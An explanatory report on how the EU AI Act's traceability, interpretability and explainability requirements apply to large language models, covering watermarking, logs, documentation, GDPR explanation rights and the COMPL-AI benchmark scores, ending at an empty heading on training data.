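# Traceability and interpretability as unmet requirements in assessing large language models

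## What traceability and interpretability mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and many companies and public bodies build them into their own software. Assessors look for traceability and interpretability in these models. Traceability is the ability to follow something back to its origin, for example a paragraph to the program that wrote it. Interpretability is how far a person can correctly understand what the model's output means and how it came about. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation of June 2024, contains requirements for both. These requirements are harder to apply to a language model than to older software because of how the model works.

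### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a text, called its context, and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then picks a word at random, weighted by these probabilities. This is called sampling. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the context and computes new probabilities, in which "the" has a probability of 0.77. The chance that the text continues "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 34 per cent. The program repeats these steps until the answer is complete. Because it picks words at random, the same question can produce different answers.

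The program predicts tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. Most English words are a single token, but a twelve-word German title in the same textbook is split into 27 tokens.

The probabilities come from a neural network, a set of computing units that multiply their inputs by numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run billions of tokens of text through the network, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights a little each time the network predicts the wrong token. The resulting model can continue a text but has not been trained specifically to answer requests. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has chosen the better one, and finally on problems with checkable answers, such as math problems. After that, the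 weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can run the model on their own machines. Others keep the weights private and offer access only through an app or a programming interface.

Each correction during training changes weights that earlier texts have already changed, and the finished weights contain no record of which document contributed what. The random draw leaves no recognisable sign in the text unless whoever runs the model arranges for one. Any traceability therefore has to come from something people add to the model or keep alongside it.

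### Four meanings of traceability

Suppose someone asks a library's chatbot who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and it produces a page about Charles Darwin. At least four people could ask for that page to be traceable, and each would want something different.

Traceability from a text to the system that generated it would let a teacher find out whether a machine wrote a page in a student's essay, and which one. The main tool for this is the watermark, a statistical pattern that the provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) introduces by slightly adjusting the choice of words during sampling. A detector with the right key can find the pattern if the text is long enough for a statistical test, and two words such as "Charles Darwin" are far too few.

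A biographer of Darwin who recognises a sentence in a language model's answer wants to know whether it came from her book. She needs traceability from the answer to the training data, which requires access to that data and a method of searching it or estimating which texts influenced the answer.

After a complaint about the page, the library's manager wants to know which version of the model was running on the afternoon in question, what the visitor typed, and whether the software fetched any documents first. Finding out requires traceability from an event to a log. The model keeps no record of the exchange once it is over, so the log exists only if the surrounding software writes one.

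Lastly, a regulator wants to know what data the developers chose, what tests they ran and what the results were. This is traceability from a model to its development records, and it can fail even where the records exist. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a year of preparing release decisions at the bank BNP Paribas, where staff wrote the documentation after the tests. As engineers repeated or updated a test, the document on file could lose its connection to the run it described. In one review, somebody asked which tests had produced a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI. The files already contained every fact needed to answer, but staff had to go through a 209-line log to find the ten relevant responses.

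A single model can do well on some of these and badly on the rest, as Olmo 3 shows. Its developer, the American non-profit institute Ai2, released the model with its datasets, intermediate versions and the other components used to make it, so outsiders can trace it back to its development records in unusual detail. Ai2 also advertises "full traceability back to training data", and had introduced a tool for this purpose, OLMoTrace, with earlier Olmo models. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) presents OLMoTrace as a way to inspect where a model "may have learned" certain word sequences. The "may" is important because finding the same words in the training data does not prove that they caused the answer.

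Olmo 3, however, offers no assurance that a text can be traced to the system that produced it. Anyone can download the weights and run them with their own software, including their own sampling step. A provider of open weights doesn't control that step, so it cannot guarantee that a watermark applied there will be present in the text. This problem motivates *MarkTune* (2025), a paper on watermarking open-weight models. Whoever runs the copy also decides whether to keep logs, regardless of how open Ai2 is about the training.

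Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not publish, is close to the opposite case. *The Ghost in the Text*, a commentary by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, says Anthropic announced on 2 August 2026, the day the Act's duty to mark generated text took effect, that it would watermark text from new Claude models. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that other large providers also adopted text watermarks at that time. But Jurafsky and Martin point out that outsiders do not know the details of how companies train closed models. In the library example, the teacher may get an answer about Claude, but the biographer gets none.

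An assessor therefore learns very little from a bare statement that a model is or is not traceable, and the same is true of test results. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) turned the Act into measurable requirements for language models, but its only traceability test is for a detectable watermark. A model could score zero on that test and still have excellent logs and complete documentation.

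### Interpretability, explainability and calibration

Some programs are almost inherently interpretable. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions whose rules people can readily interpret. Suppose a lender uses one to check whether an applicant's income is above €30,000 and, if so, whether her debts are below €10,000. The lender refuses an applicant with an income of €35,000 and debts of €12,000 because her debts are too high. With debts of €9,000, she would have got the loan. The steps that produce the decision are also the explanation for it.

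The weights of a large language model specify exactly what it computes, but they are nearly useless to a reader. Someone who read the numbers in Llama 3.1 405B at one per second would need almost 13,000 years. The main obstacle, however, is that no single number stands for a rule such as "debts must be below €10,000", because whatever the model has learned about debt is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Publishing a model's weights, as Ai2 does, therefore helps much more with traceability than with interpretability.

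Lenders may be right to keep to decision trees for some decisions, but CERRE notes that simpler models usually predict less accurately, since the accuracy of complex models often comes from relationships in the data that a simple model cannot capture. A small decision tree also cannot summarise a contract or answer a letter. The alternative is to keep the complex model and apply a separate method afterwards to explain either one output or the model's average behaviour. Lenders then have to establish whether that explanation is true, which they don't have to do with a decision tree.

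CERRE finds no clear consensus on what transparency, interpretability and explainability mean, and observes that writers sometimes use them interchangeably. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, drew on experimental psychology to argue that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements. In a 2023 framework, the institute linked transparency to "what happened" in a system, explainability to "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability to "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. The difference between "how" and "why" is slight, and it is easier to separate the concepts by what would count as a failure of each.

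A lender might replace its decision tree with a language model. The model might then rate one application "high risk" with 90 per cent confidence, and give as its reason that the applicant has changed jobs too often.

- Interpretability fails if the loan officer misunderstands the output, for instance by taking "high risk" as a suspicion of fraud when it means a likelihood of late payment, or has no correct idea of how such a result comes about.
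- Explainability is the ability to give reasons for a particular output that are true of how the program produced it. It fails if the applicant's postcode in fact tipped the result and her job history played no part. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reports what actually produced the answer.
- Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It fails if, of all the applications that the model rates with 90 per cent confidence, it is right about only 60 per cent.

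None of these properties guarantees another. A model that relies on postcodes can be perfectly calibrated, so that nine out of ten judgments it makes with 90 per cent confidence are correct, and still give a false reason every time. An officer may easily understand a false reason, and a clear and plausible one is more likely to mislead her. A faithful account of the computation that ran to several million numbers would tell her nothing she could understand.

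Guldimann and colleagues treat interpretability and explainability as separate requirements, but they found that most methods for examining the inside of a language model did not scale to realistic use. They measured calibration instead of interpretability, and they concede that this leaves out "certain aspects of full interpretability". This understates the omission. A loan officer can use a calibration score to decide how far to rely on the model's judgments as a group, but the score contains no information about why the model judged a particular applicant as it did.

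### From the 2019 guidelines to Recital 27

The European demand for traceability and explainability is older than the chatbots to which assessors now apply it. An independent expert group appointed by the European Commission published draft ethics guidelines for AI in December 2018 and, after receiving more than 500 comments, the final text on 8 April 2019. The group added a self-assessment checklist in July 2020. The guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency. In the summary on the Commission's page for *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), transparency covers the data, the system and the business model, and "traceability mechanisms" can help achieve it. Developers should also explain an AI system's decisions in a way that suits the person concerned. The summary does not mention marking generated text.

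The legislators adopted the idea in *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act, which defines transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that "allows appropriate traceability and explainability". The definition also includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, informing deployers (the organisations that use the system in their work) of its capabilities and limitations, and informing affected people of their rights. The recital does not use the word "interpretability". The requirement that deployers be able to interpret a system's output comes from the Act's articles on high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as credit or hiring.

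A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble of an EU law. It gives reasons for the law and helps courts interpret the articles, but it creates no duties. Recital 27 describes the experts' seven principles as "non-binding" and leaves the binding requirements to the rest of the Act. A provider therefore cannot breach Recital 27 itself, and an assessor who objects to missing logs or unmarked text has to find the article that requires logging or marking.

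The phrase is difficult to apply even as guidance, and Guldimann and colleagues use it to illustrate why the Act's requirements are hard to test. Lawmakers often choose words like "appropriate" on purpose, to leave judges some discretion, but the word sets no level that an engineer could test a model against. Suitable technical tools for explainability were also lacking.

### Three kinds of failure

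When a model falls short of one of these requirements, an assessor needs to know the cause, because the remedy depends on it.

Sometimes a requirement is unmet because the technique for meeting it does not exist. In 2024 Guldimann and colleagues judged that there were no adequate tools for explaining what a language model generates. They acknowledged that a user can prompt a model to give reasons for its answer, but considered such reasons too unreliable. The provider cannot fix this by disclosing more, because it does not have the explanation either. The remaining options are further research or, where reasons are indispensable, using another kind of program.

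In other cases the technique exists, but the provider withholds the information it needs. A tool that searches training data can work for Olmo because Ai2 publishes the data. Guldimann and colleagues had no access to the training data for most of the twelve models they tested, so they had to use part of the Pile, a public collection of texts, to check whether the models had memorised personal details. A law or contract can help in such cases by obliging the provider to give the assessor access to its files.

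In other cases, no valid test exists. A provider may offer explanations of its model's answers, but nobody can determine whether they are good enough. According to Quériaux and colleagues, explainability still had no agreed technical definition in 2026, and their software refers the question to named human reviewers instead of computing a score. Using calibration as a substitute for interpretability is another example, though it is easier to overlook because the calibration test does produce a number. In all these cases, the assessment should record the property as "not measured", because a zero would imply that somebody had looked for it and found it missing.

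A requirement can have several of these problems at once. In 2024, explainability lacked both a technique and a test. The missing test was arguably more serious, because without one, a researcher who found a way to explain a model's answers would have had trouble proving that it worked.

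## Which legal duties apply, to whom and from when

An assessor has to establish that a requirement applies to somebody before recording that a language model fails it. The AI Act attaches its duties to particular products, uses and companies, so a model that creates few duties in a recipe app can create many in a hiring tool. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, so guides written before then often give the wrong dates.

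### Model or system, high-risk or not, provider or deployer

Llama 3.1 405B is a model, a set of weights that needs software around it to do anything. The library's chatbot is a system, with a model as one of its parts. Articles 11 to 14 and Article 50 cover systems, while Article 53 covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models. A company that sells a product containing its own model has duties for both the model and the system, because the Act then treats the model as being on the market too, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

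Guldimann and colleagues tested models, so their results cannot show whether a product built on one of those models keeps logs or lets users override it.

If the object is a system, the assessor next asks whether it is high-risk. Article 6 classifies a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a lift or a medical device that EU law requires an outside body to assess. The second is when the system's use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of such uses, including exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan.

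Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose the provider intends, so a general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because a loan officer could ask it about an applicant. Article 6(3) also exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task such as sorting incoming forms. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so it cannot apply to a tool that scores loan applicants.

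The Omnibus narrowed the product route. AI that a manufacturer uses only for convenience, user assistance or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Machinery moved to its own sectoral law, though Reed Smith notes that toys, lifts and medical devices stay under the Act's high-risk rules.

An organisation's duties also depend on whether it is a provider or a deployer. A company that puts a system on the market under its own name is a provider, even if somebody else developed the system for it. A downstream provider builds its own system on somebody else's model. If that system is high-risk, the downstream provider has all the provider duties, even if it has never seen the model's training data.

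Under Article 25, the user of an AI system can become its provider without anyone signing anything. If a recruiter subscribes to a general chatbot and sets it up to rank job applicants, the recruiter has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one and becomes its provider. The chatbot's original provider must then hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The article prescribes no form for this, so a line in the terms of use may be enough.

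It is much harder to become the provider of a model by modifying it. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's threshold, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A bank that trained Llama 3.1 405B further on 100 million tokens of loan files, in a single pass, would use less than a hundred-thousandth of the original computing power.

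### What the articles demand

Three of the four kinds of traceability have a basis in the Act. Articles 11 and 53 cover development records. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation that shows authorities how the system complies. Small companies may use a simplified form. The Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps" with fewer than 750 employees.

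*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". It sets minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by features such as their faces. For a loan system, it specifies only the purposes the logs must serve, such as spotting new risks, and the provider must decide what to record.

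Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. According to the European Commission, the marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. The article requires this only as far as is technically feasible, and it exempts tools that merely help with standard editing. Providers may follow the Commission's code of practice on marking, but signing it creates no legal presumption that they comply.

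No article requires anyone to trace an individual answer to its training data. The closest duty, in Article 53, is to publish a summary of the content used for training. Darwin's biographer might learn from such a summary that the developers used a large collection of books, but not whether a particular sentence in an answer came from her book.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Article 53 also requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information public, is exempt from the first two duties but must still have the copyright policy and provide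 the training summary.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per weight per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, that gives 6 × 405 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the exemption would not be available whatever the licence. A smaller open model such as Olmo 3 could qualify. Its developer, Ai2, publishes far more than the law would then require, but another developer could release its weights under the same kind of licence and write no documentation for the companies that use them.

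*Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They also need instructions for use that state, among other things, how accurate the system is and how the provider measured this. The requirement for explanations is weaker, because the instructions need only describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose system has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe, but it would still have to make the output interpretable.

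Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who supervise it can understand its limits, resist trusting it automatically, interpret its output correctly, and disregard the output or stop the system. Calibration would help with all of this, but the Act does not explicitly require it.

Under *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III can demand an explanation from the deployer. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

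### The dates, and whether Article 86 moved

| Provision | Who owes the duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 11 to 14: documentation, logs, interpretable output, oversight | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit and hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 50(2): marking | Provider of a system that generates content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
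| Article 53: model documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Provider of a general-purpose model | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| Article 86: explanation of a decision | Deployer of an Annex III system | 2 August 2026 on paper; practical effect before December 2027 uncertain |

Parliament and the Council said they delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both behind schedule. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply before there was an agreed way to measure compliance.

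The Omnibus delayed the marking duty in Article 50(2) by four months, to 2 December 2026, but only for systems already on the market. A chatbot launched in September 2026 had to mark its text from its first day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the December date in one place without mentioning this limit.

High-risk systems already on sale have longer to comply. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the rules begin, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An assessor therefore has to find out when the first unit went on the market, and that date may be missing from the files.

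Parliament and the Council did not directly postpone Article 86. Under the amended Article 113, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except where the article provides otherwise. Its exception for high-risk systems covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A consumer manual from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the right, and the Omnibus does not change this date.

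A bank that received a request under Article 86 today would still have two plausible arguments for refusing it. First, Article 86 covers decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6(2), the rule that makes those systems high-risk, has been postponed until December 2027. The bank could argue that no system has that status until then. Second, the amended Article 111(2) provides that "this Regulation", and not only its chapter on high-risk systems, applies to operators of older systems only after a significant design change. Operators include deployers, so on a literal reading this exemption extends to Article 86.

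The refused applicant could reply that anyone can read the list in Annex III today, and that lawmakers, who moved many other dates individually, would have moved this one too if they had wanted to. The argument from Article 111(2) looks harder to answer because it relies on express wording. It would also still apply after 2027, so a loan system that went on sale in 2026 and never changed much could stay outside Article 86 for years. Assessors should record Article 86 as formally in force and note that its effect on existing systems is unsettled.

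### The older right under data-protection law

The applicant may be able to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, instead of Article 86. The GDPR has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person contest the decision and have a human look at it. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

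A bank might avoid the "solely" condition by having an employee click "approve". The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it.

On 27 February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court addressed what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, CK's credit score was in fact good. She took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute over what the agency had to tell her eventually reached the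 Court.

The Court found that CK was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, as summarised in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula, which most people could not understand, nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

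Companies often reply that their scoring method is a trade secret. The Court accepted that this interest must be considered. As the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains, a company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot automatically deny access when a trade secret is at stake.

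This procedure assumes that the company has the information. Dun & Bradstreet could give a judge its own scoring method, but a bank that uses a closed language model through an API cannot give a judge the model's weights, because it doesn't have them.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published the argument that the new right will therefore have limited impact beyond that of the GDPR. The new right does cover one important group of cases that the GDPR may not cover, in which a human really makes the decision but an AI system's output informs it.

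### How much explanation is enough

Within weeks of the judgment, lawyers were interpreting it differently. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) summarised it as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it". Taylor Wessing (2025) took it to require "detailed information on the data and formulas". At least three kinds of explanation could fall between these two readings.

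A lender could name the main factors, for example that the applicant's debts were high for her income and that she had missed two payments. This form of explanation is the closest match to Article 86, which requires the "main elements of the decision". It is also the one in which she could most easily spot a mistake, such as a missed payment that belongs to somebody with the same name. But the lender decides which factors are "main", and if her postcode changed the result, it has a strong incentive to leave that out.

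The lender could instead tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with debts of €9,000 rather than €12,000. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different outcome. The applicant learns what to do next, the lender keeps its method private, and an inspector can check the statement by rerunning the system with the lower figure.

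With a language model, one rerun is not enough, because the random choice of words can change the answer. If debts of €9,000 lead to approval in six runs out of ten, the lender's statement is only partly true. However many reruns confirm the statement about debts, it could still conceal that a different postcode would also have changed the result.

That is the best argument for disclosing the actual computation. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, published by the European consumer organisation BEUC in January 2026, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski on this point. She argued in 2019 that what a person needs to see depends on the right she wants to use. Someone with a right to correct errors has to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see which factors the decision used. CK had a good score but was refused, and a summary by the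 agency that scored her could hardly settle whether the score or the refusal was wrong.

BEUC wants explanations to cover the specific data used and how the system reached the outcome, in enough detail for a consumer to recognise a breach of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight. It does not ask for source code. Its position goes beyond Article 86, which mentions neither the specific data used nor how the system reached the outcome. Recital 171 gives the position some support, because it provides that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

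The case against giving applicants the computation is strong, especially for language models. A model like Llama 3.1 405B performs about 400 billion multiplications for every token, so a printout would be the sort of unintelligible disclosure that the Court rejected. An expert working for an authority could do more with access to the system, for instance by changing the postcode in a thousand old applications and counting how many results change.

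The most workable reading is that the applicant gets an explanation she can understand, and that an authority or court gets access to the system when somebody doubts that explanation. The explanation can list the factors behind the result or the changes that would have led to a different one. Either way it has to be true, because the Court required an account of the procedure behind the "actual" profiling, in a passage that BEUC quotes. A reason that a language model composes afterwards, and that played no part in the result, fails this test however clear it is.

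### A bank, a language model and a refused loan

Suppose a bank buys loan-assessment software from a small company, which built it on a large developer's closed model. The software reads an application for a €15,000 loan, rates it "high risk" and drafts a refusal letter. A loan officer reviews the rating, agrees and sends the letter.

- The model's developer already owes the software company documentation on the model's capabilities and limitations under Article 53, along with the copyright policy, the public training summary and technical documentation for the authorities. From December 2027, Article 25 will also require a written agreement that settles what information and technical access the software company gets. Releasing the model under a free licence would not remove that duty, and the Omnibus made breaches of it punishable by fines.
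- The software company is a downstream provider. It must already mark the text its system generates, including the draft letter, unless an exemption applies. If the software first goes on sale after the high-risk rules begin on 2 December 2027, or changes significantly after that date, the company must also meet Articles 11 to 14. That means technical documentation, automatic logs, output that a loan officer can interpret, instructions for use, and controls that let the officer overrule the rating.
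- The bank is the deployer. It owes the applicant an explanation under the GDPR if the decision was in substance automated, and perhaps under Article 86 if it was not. Once the high-risk rules apply to the software, the bank must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep the logs, tell applicants that it uses such a system, and assess the effect on their fundamental rights.

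The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive adds a right that fits this case better than either. It entitles borrowers to a clear explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if a person takes the final decision. The directive requires national rules to apply from 20 November 2026.

Despite the officer's review, a court could well conclude that the bank draws strongly on the rating, the test in the SCHUFA case, if she agrees with 98 ratings out of 100 and spends half a minute on each.

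The bank may have to tell the applicant why the software rated her "high risk", but no one is clearly required to give the bank a true account of that result. The developer's documentation describes the model in general, and the software company has to describe explanation features only if the software has any. The bank can try to get more information by contract, but the developer may not know why she got that rating either.

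The bank could also use the model only to extract income and debts from the documents, then apply fixed limits with a decision tree like the one described earlier. It could then truthfully report both the figures and the limits, though it would probably lose some accuracy. It would still have to check the extraction, since a model that misreads €2,000 of debts as €12,000 can cause a wrong refusal even when the explanation accurately states the figures and limits used.

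If the bank had built the software itself, it would owe the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. It could also owe both if its staff set up a general chatbot to score applicants, because that would change the chatbot's purpose, as the recruiter did.

### China and California

China began to require labels on generated text on 1 September 2025, almost a year before the EU did, when rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies took effect. If generated text could confuse or mislead the public, providers must put a visible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable place in between. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as generated and names the service. Because metadata is stored in the file, copying a paragraph into an email leaves the hidden label behind. The rules encourage but do not require watermarks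 in the content itself.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in their output and offer a free detection tool. In 2025, legislators postponed the Act to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's marking duty under Article 50(2) began. The Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so a text-only chatbot could comply with Californian law while breaching Article 50(2).

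California is closer to the EU on documentation. From 1 January 2026, a separate law, AB 2013, requires developers of publicly available generative systems to post a description of their training data. They must list the sources, give the approximate number of data points, and disclose whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. Like the EU's training summary, the description covers the data as a whole and does not connect any of it to a particular answer.

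## How the duties were turned into scores, and what models scored

None of the European duties sets a score that a model must reach, so anyone comparing models must first decide what to measure. ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT in Sofia and the company LatticeFlow AI did this in COMPL-AI, a free test suite for language models released on 16 October 2024. A European Commission spokesperson welcomed it as "a first step" (quoted in INSAIT, 2024), though it is not an official audit.

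The 2024 scores are now out of date, because newer models have replaced the twelve tested and large providers have since begun to mark the text their models generate. The list of requirements is less dated, and the bank BNP Paribas still used it in 2026.

### From principles to benchmarks

Guldimann and colleagues, who built the suite, started from the six principles that Recital 27 defines. (It also names a seventh, accountability, without defining it.) For each principle, they gathered what the articles require and restated it as properties of language models that researchers already study. They then looked for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure those properties. For example, Article 50(1) requires that people be informed when they are dealing with an AI system. They turned this into the requirement "Disclosure of AI Presence". Its benchmark has 74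 yes/no questions, some of them misleading, and the score is the share of questions on which the model denies being human.

The exercise produced eighteen technical requirements, and twelve of them have benchmarks:

- robustness and resistance to cyberattacks
- suitability of the training data, copyright and privacy
- capabilities, interpretability, disclosure of AI presence and traceability
- bias, fairness and harmful content

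Three of the other six require documentation: a general description of the model, a summary of its evaluations and a summary of its risks. Environmental impact is assessed from a form about the training hardware. Guldimann and colleagues found no usable test for the last two, explainability and corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse what a system has done).

Two of their choices affect how an assessor can use the results. First, they combined the requirements for high-risk systems with those for general-purpose models and scored every model against all of them. Interpretability and explainability are tagged as high-risk requirements, so a poor score on them would create no legal problem for the provider of a recipe chatbot, which isn't a high-risk system. Second, they tested models without the surrounding software, so they derived no requirements from the principle of human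 oversight.

COMPL-AI uses one interpretation of terms such as "explainability" and "traceability", and another team could have interpreted them differently. Robin Staab, one of its developers, said in Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?* that without a standard interpretation of such terms, companies cannot tell whether their models comply.

### Twelve zeros for traceability

All twelve models scored 0.00 for traceability. The test requires a provider to offer one service that generates watermarked text and another that detects the watermark. The tester gives the model 1,000 creative-writing prompts and measures how often the detector recognises the resulting texts, how often it still recognises them after another program has paraphrased them, and how often it wrongly flags human-written texts. If the false alarm rate exceeds 1 per cent, the score is 0, because an innocent student could be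 accused of plagiarism. Otherwise the score is the average of the two recognition rates. A detector that recognised 96 per cent of the original texts and 60 per cent of the paraphrased ones would score 0.78.

All twelve models scored zero without being tested, because none had an available watermark. Guldimann and colleagues gave the nine open-weight models a zero because the usual watermarking method is incompatible with open release. The other three, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were closed models whose providers did not offer the two services.

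The zero can still be defended, because the Act is meant to make generated text detectable, and text without a detectable mark fails that aim whatever the reason. If the researchers had entered "not applicable", a provider could have kept its average from falling by offering no watermark. But a provider gets the same zero whether it had no watermark, used one privately without sharing the detector, or had a detector that raised too many false alarms.

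Guldimann and colleagues also went further than their evidence when they wrote that the models "do not comply" with Article 50(2). That duty would not apply for almost two years, and it falls on providers of systems. They concede elsewhere in the paper that they cannot turn scores into conclusions about compliance until official standards exist. An assessor who cites the result today should describe it as "no watermark available for testing, 2024".

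### What the interpretability scores measured

Four of the eight requirements under the transparency principle have scores. The table gives these scores as Guldimann and colleagues published them, along with their average and the average recalculated without traceability.

| Model | Capabilities | Interpretability | Disclosure of AI | Traceability | Transparency average | Average without traceability |
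|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.91 | none | 1.00 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
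| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.52 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Yi-34B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

For interpretability, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.98, nine models scored between 0.80 and 0.93, and Qwen1.5-72B scored 0.61. Claude 3 Opus has no score. These are among the better results in the suite. For fairness, by comparison, the twelve models scored between 0.37 and 0.63.

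The problem with these scores is that both tests under this heading measure calibration. In one, the model answers a trivia question and then, in a second prompt, assesses whether its answer was correct. In the other, the model has to identify a film from a row of emojis, and the test compares the probability it gives each title with the correct answers. Qwen1.5-72B scored 0.79 on the trivia test and 0.43 on the emoji test, so its poor result is largely due to the emoji test.

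A model can do well on such tests while knowing little. Llama 2-7B had the lowest capability score of the twelve models, 0.48, but scored 0.80 for interpretability. This is reasonable for calibration, since a weak model is well calibrated if it is suitably unsure of its answers. But it is odd for a measure of interpretability, because the loan officer who takes "high risk" to mean suspected fraud would misunderstand a model that scored 0.98 just as easily.

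Explainability does not appear in the results, even as a score of zero, so a reader who looks only at the scores could miss that the Act mentions it.

### Training data, copyright and privacy

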